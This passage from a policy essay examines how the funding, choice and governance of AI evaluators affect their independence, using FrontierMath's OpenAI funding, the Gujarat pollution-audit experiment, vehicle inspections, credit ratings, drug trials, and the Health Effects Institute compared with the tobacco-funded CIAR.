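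3. Look at the type of audit. Public and private auditors can divide the work within the same industry.

In cybersecurity at nuclear plants, for example, public bodies judge the evidence and oversee the auditors because an accident could be catastrophic, much of the relevant information is restricted, and there are few operators. These bodies and the plants' internal auditors both collect evidence, and all types of auditor help develop the methods.

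For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the tests most critical to safety, especially "white-box" tests, in which the evaluator can examine the model's inner workings, and "gray-box" tests, in which the evaluator has partial access. Private evaluators, overseen by a public authority, could handle "black-box" tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, and audits of a company's governance and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

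The evidence for this division is weaker than the three steps suggest. As the paper acknowledges, its case studies describe who audits each industry but don't measure how well the audits work. It assumes that an arrangement is effective when it suits the industry's risks, so the comparison can't show whether public auditors find more faults. Some of its measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to estimate public concern. A chart of the nine industries describes the "criticality" of advanced AI as unclear.

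The argument about sensitive information is stronger because it doesn't depend on the comparison. A government can give its own staff security clearances and a legal right of entry, and it has good reasons not to send instructions for a biological weapon to a dozen private firms. Yet some of the deepest access has gone to METR, a private nonprofit that was the first to embed an evaluator inside a leading developer.

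Public ownership replaces dependence on a developer with dependence on politicians. A minister can change an institute's leader, budget or priorities without changing its ownership. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names show that the institutes' purposes can shift with their governments', though they don't prove that anyone changed a test result.

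Governments also have interests in AI, because they buy AI systems and want their domestic industry to grow. CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he was unwilling to impede the industry's growth. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so its staff work for an administration that might not welcome a finding that a leading American model is too dangerous to sell, though they may publish one anyway. An ownership test would show that they have no tie to the developer, but it would not detect this pressure.

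### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for an outside test. Epoch AI built this benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, from original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. It measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but a developer could fund a safety benchmark on the same terms.

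Epoch announced the benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, that scored just over 25 per cent on it. Epoch had reported scores below 2 per cent for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned OpenAI's support. Many of the people who worked on the problems hadn't known about the funding either.

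Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising and would withhold. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for this second permission before the November launch, and OpenAI gave it before the o3 announcement.

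The secrecy did more damage than the funding alone would have. If readers had known in November who owned the problems, they could have treated o3's score with more caution in December. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch also said that the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

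It was harder to establish whether OpenAI's access had inflated the score. In a reply under the LessWrong post, Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the withheld problems, as The Decoder reported. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that one Epoch official had implied that the withheld set already existed while Glazer was saying that the team was still working on it.

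OpenAI would still have had an advantage if it had kept its promise. A developer can learn from an answer key without training on it. For example, it could see which kinds of problem its model gets wrong and improve the model's skills on them, or choose the settings that produce the best score. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do this because they couldn't see the problems.

Later results give some reassurance. Epoch added a harder section, Tier 4, and OpenAI had access to 28 of its 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model that came after o3, solved eight of the 48 at least once. Five of the eight were among the 20 problems that OpenAI couldn't see. The model therefore solved 25 per cent of the hidden problems and about 11 per cent of the visible ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it had memorised answers. Eight is a small number,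 the hidden problems may have been easier, and the result cannot settle what happened with o3. But this comparison was possible only because Epoch withheld some problems from OpenAI.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding before they took part, and to disclose sponsorship and data access publicly. On its page for the current version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also reports there that its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing another 12. An ownership test would have flagged OpenAI's funding in 2024 but missed the faulty problems, which would have made the scores unreliable whoever had funded the benchmark.

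Epoch's newer tests reduce the advantage that a sponsor can buy. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of questions that no mathematician had solved, so there is no longer an answer key for a sponsor to buy. A program called a verifier checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch alone owns this set and will sell the verifiers to anyone, although OpenAI was the only buyer when the set was launched in July 2026. Buyers still have an advantage because they can check their models' attempts as often as they like, while other people have to email their solutions to Epoch.

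*FrontierMath Erdős*, from September 2026, contains 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proofs in a language that a computer can check. Epoch AI published the problems and the code, and set a budget of $300 for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the main run, and four other models solved none. Anyone who distrusts Epoch because of its clients can repeat the test on a model they have access to. When a test is public and a computer can mark the answers, being able to repeat it matters more than who the evaluator's clients are. Few safety tests meet both conditions. An evaluator can't publish a detailed exam on making a pathogen, and people may disagree about whether a model's answer was dangerous, so readers have to rely more on what they know about the evaluator.

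### Donors, careers and shared views

Donations can also create dependence. Coefficient Giving has provided about 96 per cent of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount, and one grant in October 2026 accounts for nearly half of its total. Few people would call an evaluator independent if a developer supplied that share of its income, though the comparison isn't exact because Coefficient Giving doesn't sell the models that Epoch tests. Adan and colleagues trust philanthropic grants because the funder can't withdraw them at will, but this applies only during the funded period. An evaluator that will need another grant after that still has a reason to keep its donor happy.

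Some donors have also invested in developers. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, took part in the same round. These investments don't show that either man has influenced a result, and both have long supported work on AI risk. Their interests could even conflict, since a donor who fears AI may want alarming findings, while an investor in Anthropic may prefer those findings to be about other companies' models. A rule against gifts from developers' employees would not cover either man, and extending it to investors would exclude some of the field's largest donors.

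Staff carry interests with them when they change jobs. Because the field is young and few people have the right skills, the same people often work for both developers and evaluators over their careers. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. This career gave him rare knowledge of how developers work, but an outsider might wonder whether he can judge OpenAI as harshly as someone who never worked there.

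Past ties can also make people more willing to share information with evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Both had worked for evaluators, Balesni at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Whichever account is right, former evaluators who work at a developer may know what information outside evaluators need. Banning moves between evaluators and developers would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also leave developers with fewer employees who have this knowledge.

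Rules can set a waiting period before a new job or require the sale of shares, but they can't remove friendships or shared beliefs. Evaluators and developers' staff who have the same social circles and worries may overlook the same things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Shared views could lead to either outcome without any payment. For example, an evaluator who cares mainly about losing control of AI may test for that well but never check whether a model gives worse medical advice to poor patients.

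METR also has an intellectual stake in how developers manage risk. It helped develop the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since based their safety policies on that idea. METR has advised developers on these policies and reviews some developers' risk assessments. It takes no money for the reviews, but it may find it hard to conclude that an approach it helped create doesn't work.

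Evaluators reply that what matters is whether they could survive a dispute with a developer. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said that the organization depended little on official relationships with developers, and that being cut off would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. This is a better test than a list of donors because it measures what the evaluator would lose by publishing something unwelcome.

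METR would pass this test easily on money, but less easily on access to models. It labels each of its risk assessments either as a partnership or as having no company involvement. The three without company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Its assessments of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic were all partnerships, so METR could lose access to much of what it examines if it fell out with either company.

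## What happens when the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector?

The best evidence on how choice and payment affect an inspector comes from outside AI. Pollution auditors, vehicle testers, credit-rating agencies and factory inspectors have taken fees from the people they inspect. In a few cases, researchers could compare these inspectors' reports with independent measurements or with reports by inspectors who worked on different terms.

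### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting factories. The factory hired and paid the auditor, which sent its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an audit firm for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and factories all said the system produced unreliable information, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

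The researchers worked with the regulator to change the terms for about half of the 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they selected at random. The other factories kept the old system. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool instead of a fee from the factory.
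- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, unannounced repeats of the auditor's measurements, on a random 20 per cent of readings. Half of these took place within 10 days of the audit.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

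Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect it. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had also reported readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit for 73 per cent of factories, while the back-checks found such readings at only 19 per cent. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

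The table covers all the pollutants and gives approximate figures, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. For suspended particles, though, auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of factories just inside the limit, while the back-checks placed 14 per cent there.

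Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the reformed system than at the others. This is the most useful result for designing AI evaluation, because it suggests that the terms of the work, rather than the auditors' character, explain most of the change. The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare the same firms' readings directly with back-checks, because there are fewer readings and the result could more easily be due to chance.

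The factories with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the estimate falls by up to half if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

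The regulator's use of penalties probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened a factory with closure or had its electricity cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It does not establish that a central pool would work if companies still chose their auditors, or that random assignment would work without back-checks. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers thought some parts would fail alone. For example, if auditors had been paid more but not checked, they could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers.

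The bonuses are a partial exception because they started a year later. When they began, reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the timing was not randomised, so another change that year could explain the jump.

The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They measured its effects for only two years, and they warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

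### When customers can shop around

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets drivers choose where to take it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses this arrangement to study how competition affects inspectors who cannot compete on price. It compares each station's pass rate with the number of rivals within 0.2 miles, using data from 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

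Each extra rival raised the pass rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent. On the most cautious estimate, one more rival leads a station to pass one in every 100 cars that should fail. The effect is small, and busy areas could have higher pass rates for other reasons, so the researchers looked for signs of deliberate leniency. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby, presumably because they had no customers to lose. Competition also raised pass rates for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer cars, which the rules made harder to get through the test after a mechanic had erased their fault codes.

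Competition has had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many stations may operate in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least 10 years old. After a new competitor arrived, existing stations' pass rate for the combined emissions and safety inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate for emissions alone rose by about five points from 90 per cent, so they rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution near these markets rose by about 20 per cent.

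The effect was strongest where the new station ended a monopoly. Barahona and colleagues argue that this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had rivals and may have been lenient before another one opened. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many stations, they again found almost no effect. They compare the same vehicles and stations before and after a rival arrives, which is more convincing than comparing different neighbourhoods. But the government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles was growing, so the timing wasn't random.

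Drivers in Chile pay for the inspection whether or not the local station has a rival, so payment by the driver can't explain why stations become more lenient when a competitor arrives. The difference is that drivers can then take their cars elsewhere. This supports a governance criterion, since it suggests that taking away the customer's choice can improve an inspector's honesty even if the customer still pays. Letting AI developers choose among several licensed evaluators, as some American states and members of Congress propose, could make those evaluators more lenient too. Barahona and colleagues favour giving each market to a single station, or assigning drivers to stations and making it costly to switch.

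Tighter technical standards alone do not solve the problem. Pierce and Snyder studied a state that lowered its limits on vehicle emissions in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*. As soon as the new limits took effect, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing still passed.

### Who pays for ratings, factory audits and drug trials

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. It can charge either the investors who use the rating or the company that issues the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the largest agencies, switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings before and after the switch with ratings of the same bonds by its rival Moody's.

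Moody's was already charging issuers, so it provides a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and they rose to match Moody's after it began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds from which S&P could expect higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. If S&P had simply become more optimistic about the economy, its other ratings should have risen too. But the comparison doesn't show which set of ratings was more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying.

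An investor who pays for a credit rating may want a high one if they already own the company's bonds, or a low one if they have bet against the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research suggesting that clients' positions can bias the ratings they pay for, and that scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces this bias. An insurer or a large customer that paid for an AI evaluation might also prefer a particular result, so the report wouldn't necessarily be neutral just because the developer hadn't paid for it.

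Companies that buy goods from overseas factories often send auditors to check whether the factories follow a code of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied what influences these auditors. A later summary by Hugill and colleagues gives the sample as nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

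These findings are relevant to all three kinds of criteria, because a regulator that checked only who paid would miss auditors who were untrained or already familiar with the factory. The findings are less conclusive than the Gujarat results because nobody repeated the audits to check the true number of violations. Suppliers with better factories may also have been more willing to pay for audits.

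The closest parallel to a developer funding research on its own product comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported more favourable results on effectiveness and drew more favourable conclusions. Standard checks for bias in the studies' methods did not explain the difference.

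A company can influence a trial before it begins by choosing the question. It might compare its new drug with a weak rival, for example, and the researchers could then run that comparison flawlessly. An AI developer could similarly ask an evaluator to test a model for the dangers it is least likely to have. A study's conclusions can also be more favourable than its results justify. Across the six reviewed papers that checked whether conclusions agreed with results, agreement was about 17 per cent less common in industry-sponsored studies. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a digest for family doctors, notes that the reviewers could not combine another 19 papers on the size of a treatment's benefit because those papers reported their data differently and had mixed results.

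### Bias without corruption

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known what they were doing, but a conflict of interest can also distort the work of people who think they are being honest. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction". They developed the theory after a series of American financial scandals to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict has compromised them. Without anyone offering a bribe or deciding to lie, an auditor might give a good client the benefit of the doubt on a small, uncertain question, then use that decision as the precedent for a slightly larger one the next year.

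*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people with a conflict of interest believe what they say. Someone who knowingly exaggerates for a client should have a more accurate opinion in private than they state in public, so the study collected both. Affiliation with an interested party biased participants' judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public and private answers were consistent, which indicates that they believed their own biased assessments.

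If bias works this way, some common safeguards will disappoint. A penalty for lying has little effect on a person who doesn't think she is lying. Disclosing conflicts of interest, which many AI evaluators rely on, may not help much either. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002, according to a summary by Martin, that investors can't accurately adjust for a conflict that an auditor discloses, and that disclosing it could make the auditor more biased. They also thought that stricter accounting standards would achieve little, because even slight ambiguity is enough for people to reach a biased judgement.

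The Gujarat results give some reason to doubt the most pessimistic version of this theory, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. But those auditors were reading instruments, which leaves much less room for self-deception than judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Better incentives may stop auditors from faking a number but do much less to correct an auditor who sincerely interprets the evidence in the client's favour.

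### When does honesty pay?

A simple model can show how the conscious part of the problem works. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it or write a clean report. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, and q the chance that it will lose the client if it reports truthfully. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a false report, and F the cost to the auditor if that happens.

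A truthful auditor can expect to earn (1 − q)V. An auditor that lies keeps the client but risks the penalty, so it can expect V − pF. A truthful report pays when

(1 − q)V > V − pF

which simplifies to

pF > qV

In other words, the chance of exposure times the penalty must exceed the chance of losing the client times the client's value.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $2 million in future profit to an audit firm, and the firm has a 40 per cent chance of losing that profit if it issues a critical report. An honest critical report then costs the firm $800,000 on average. If a false one has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $5 million in fines and lost business, it costs the firm only $250,000 on average. The table shows how different reforms would change this result. All the numbers are invented.

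| Reform | Term it changes | Expected cost of lying (pF) | Expected cost of the truth (qV) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $250,000 | $800,000 | Lying |
| Fee comes from a central pool, but the developer still chooses the firm | None | $250,000 | $800,000 | Lying |
| Penalty doubles | F rises to $10 million | $500,000 | $800,000 | Lying |
| Firm may earn only a small share of its income from one developer | V falls to $500,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 | Truth |
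| Back-checks on 20 per cent of reports | p rises to 24 per cent | $1.2 million | $800,000 | Truth |
| Public body assigns the firm | q falls to 5 per cent | $250,000 | $100,000 | Truth |

The central pool fails here because the audit firm still needs the developer to choose it again. New York's fixed price for emissions tests has the same weakness. A bonus for accuracy gives an auditor more to lose if caught lying, so it does little unless somebody checks the audits.

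New York also gives a rough idea of how much stations stood to gain or lose. Bennett and colleagues found that failing a driver's car made the driver 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year. A recent Jeep needed over $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, about half of which was typically profit, so a regular customer could be worth around $1,100 a year to a station that also did repairs. The test itself brought in $11 or $27, depending on the area. Failing the car might bring in some repair work immediately, but the driver could also have the repairs done elsewhere. Against this, the state revoked the licences of 66 stations in 2010 and suspended another 109, together about 1.5 per cent of the number in the study.

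Penalties can only be so severe in practice. Barahona and colleagues doubt that the Chilean government could credibly threaten a station with anything worse than losing its concession. They also note that enforcement works less well when many firms cheat in the same way, because no single firm stands out. An AI evaluator with few assets could close if it faced a large fine, so a $50 million penalty might deter it no more than a $5 million one.

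The model leaves out the cost of doing the work. The researchers estimated that an auditor in Gujarat saved about $520 by not taking the measurements. If skipping the work saves c, honesty is more profitable only when pF > qV + c. A higher fee doesn't directly change this calculation, because the auditor receives the fee whether or not it does the work. But if the fee is below the cost of a proper audit, an honest auditor loses money on every job.

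### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Their reform would be harder to copy for AI developers than for factories. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, and any certified firm could measure the same pollutants. AI has few evaluators, and a team that is good at testing hacking skills may know nothing about biology, so a regulator could not assign them purely at random. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning auditors for longer than a year may be better when they need this kind of preparation.

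The honesty condition still matters when an evaluator such as METR takes no money from developers, because V can include access to the next model as well as profit. The evaluator could still lose that access under a central pool or a ban on fees.

The larger difficulty is finding out whether an AI evaluator's report was true. A back-checker in Gujarat could repeat a measurement at the same place with the same method. An AI back-checker could likewise repeat a test if it had the same model version, questions and settings. This would reveal an evaluator that had invented a result or left out failed runs. But repeating the tests can't confirm a conclusion that a model is unlikely to help an amateur build a weapon, or that a developer's safeguards are good enough, because the field has no agreed criteria for judging either.

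This uncertainty makes back-checks less effective. In the invented example, checking 20 per cent of reports made honesty more profitable than lying because every check revealed the truth. If checks could prove only 30 per cent of the false reports they covered wrong, the chance of exposure would be about 11 per cent instead of 24. The expected cost of lying would fall to about $535,000, and lying would again be more profitable. Assigning the evaluator would still work in this example because it lowers the cost of telling the truth and doesn't depend on proving a lie.

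An assigned evaluator would still have to use judgement, and the experiments on private opinions suggest that even a weak attachment to a developer could affect that judgement. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking a second team to interpret the same results before it sees the first team's conclusion. If the teams disagreed, the regulator would know that the answer was uncertain, but might not know which team was right.

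## Can a body funded by AI developers be independent if its governance is protected?

The vehicle inspections in Chile suggest that an inspector can take money from the people it inspects and stay fairly honest, as long as they can't punish it for bad news. The governance argument extends this idea to permanent bodies such as research institutes. On this view, industry money is tolerable if the industry can't appoint or dismiss the body's leaders, direct its work, cut its funding or silence it.

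A body that depends on developers' money has a very large V in the honesty condition, pF > qV, because it could lose its whole income. Good governance lowers q, the chance that a truthful report leads to that loss, but does not change V.

The argument leads to a checklist of six items.

| Item | Question to ask | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who picks the people who judge the work, and who can remove them? | Sponsors have no veto, and removal requires proof of misconduct |
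| Term length | When does a leader next need someone's approval? | Fixed terms that don't all end together |
| Budget certainty | What happens to the money after an unwelcome report? | Several years' funding committed in advance, plus reserves |
| Choice of topics | Who decides what to examine? | Sponsors may suggest subjects, but the body chooses the questions and the researchers |
| Publication | Who can delay, edit or block a report? | The body publishes all results, and sponsors see them at most a few days early |
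| Outside review | Who checks the work, and who checks the body? | Experts with no part in a project review it, and an outside authority examines the body |

Adding up a body's governance protections doesn't show how independent it is. A sponsor that chooses every topic may never need to censor a report. A long term in office protects a director from pressure but also gives her more time to grow friendly with the sponsors. Guaranteed funding, like a charitable grant, protects a body less as the renewal date approaches.

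Formal protections can also fail to cover money that researchers receive separately. Two phone industry associations partly funded Interphone, an international study of mobile phones and tumours. According to *Mobile phones and head tumours*, an international cancer organisation passed on the money, and the funders could learn the results no more than seven days before publication. But several of the researchers also received money from phone companies in their own countries.

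### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston comes close to meeting the whole list. In 1977, when the vehicle industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, a US law required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed health. Greenbaum (2022), speaking as HEI's president in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, called the result "dueling, defensive science". The two sides set up HEI in 1980 to produce research that both could trust. It typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers.

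The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. One selects research projects by competition. The other reviews the finished work, so the scientists who chose a study don't also judge it. The review committee writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with the results whether they are positive or negative. Sponsors can comment on priorities when HEI writes its five-year plan, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. HEI also takes no position on policy, because its board worries that people would read later findings as a defence of an earlier stance.

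The sponsors' say over the board is probably less of a weakness than it looks, because the EPA and the car industry usually want different things and neither is likely to accept a board full of the other's allies. The first chair, Archibald Cox, had been the special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, and he stayed for 21 years. A body sponsored only by AI developers would have no sponsor with opposing interests to object to their choice of board members.

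HEI's best-known test began with a dispute over deaths from air pollution. In 1993 the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, reported that mortality was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found that mortality was 17 per cent higher in the cities with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least. When the EPA used both studies in 1997 to support new limits on fine particles, critics demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters in white lab coats, employed by an industry-backed group, who accused the university of hiding "secret" data.

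Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to a team of its choosing. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) sets out the steps:

1. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
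2. A separate advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions early in the project.
3. Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations.
4. The team tried other statistical methods and added factors that the first researchers had left out.
5. A panel with no part in the analysis reviewed the results, and HEI published its commentary and the original researchers' response in the same volume.

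The team found a 28 per cent difference in mortality where Harvard had reported 26, and 18 per cent where the Cancer Society had reported 17. The link between pollution and death held under nearly all the alternative methods. It weakened when the team allowed for the similarity of neighbouring cities, and again when it included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The team concluded that more than one component of polluted air might be responsible.

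Companies whose engines emit fine particles supply about half of HEI's usual income, and they can't have welcomed this result. It suited the EPA, which supplies the other half, so a sceptic could say that HEI had sided with one sponsor against the other. The sulphur dioxide finding counts against that, because it made it harder to blame fine particles alone. One case can't prove that HEI is always impartial, but this one was a back-check using the original data, on a question where a great deal of money depended on the answer.

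HEI is weakest on budget certainty. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that the EPA's grants for HEI's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, so industry gave $2.36 for every dollar of those grants, up from $1.22 a year earlier. The accounts give no reason for the fall, though the timing of grants may explain part of it. EPA contracts for energy research more than doubled that year, but they fund only that subject. HEI's unrestricted reserves would cover only about seven weeks of its spending, so it could not survive for long on its own if a major sponsor left.

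### The Center for Indoor Air Research

The American tobacco companies Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard created the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) in 1988. It outwardly resembled HEI, with a stated mission of funding high-quality, objective research and a scientific advisory board to review proposals.

But tobacco executives awarded some projects directly, without review by the scientists. *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996) compared these "special-reviewed" projects with the ones the scientists had reviewed. The executives' projects were more likely to concern second-hand smoke, to support the industry's position, and to be used in its arguments against restrictions on smoking in public places. The analysis suggests that the companies may have funded the scientist-reviewed projects to make the centre more credible.

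*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) traces one of the projects that bypassed the scientific board, using about 500 documents, many of them internal to the industry. In 1992 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds proposed a national survey of exposure to second-hand smoke, specifically to help the industry oppose an expected federal rule on smoking at work. CIAR's directors approved $1.2 million for it. Reynolds scientists designed the study, and company staff did all the field work and laboratory analysis. A chemist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, presented the results to the regulator. Neither his presentations nor the published paper disclosed the full extent of the company's role.

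The study concluded that people breathed in two to four times as much second-hand smoke at home as at work. But its "smoking workplaces" included some that confined smoking to certain areas and some where participants saw nobody smoke, which lowered the average exposure at work. Participants recorded in diaries how many cigarettes people smoked near them, but the completed study's submissions to the regulator omitted these counts. When Barnes and colleagues sorted the same data by smoking policy, they found that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers.

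An assessor who examined only CIAR's scientific board would have rated CIAR well for outside review, but the assessor also needed a list of every project and how each had won its funding. The same applies to an AI evaluator that lets its own experts choose most of its tests but allows developers to commission others directly. The evaluator's other work should not make its report on a commissioned test more credible.

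CIAR closed in 1998 as part of a legal settlement between the tobacco companies and American states. Philip Morris started its own external research programme two years later, and Tobacco Tactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)* reports that its review panel had almost the same structure as CIAR's. The company later funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose president appointed its board members. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* found that the funding depended on the foundation pursuing goals that matched the company's agenda, so the foundation had little budget certainty.

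### Nuclear plants and their insurer

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) fails much of the checklist and still has a good reputation. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They pay for it, and their executives sit on its board. Teams of INPO staff and employees borrowed from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and give it a grade, which INPO doesn't publish.

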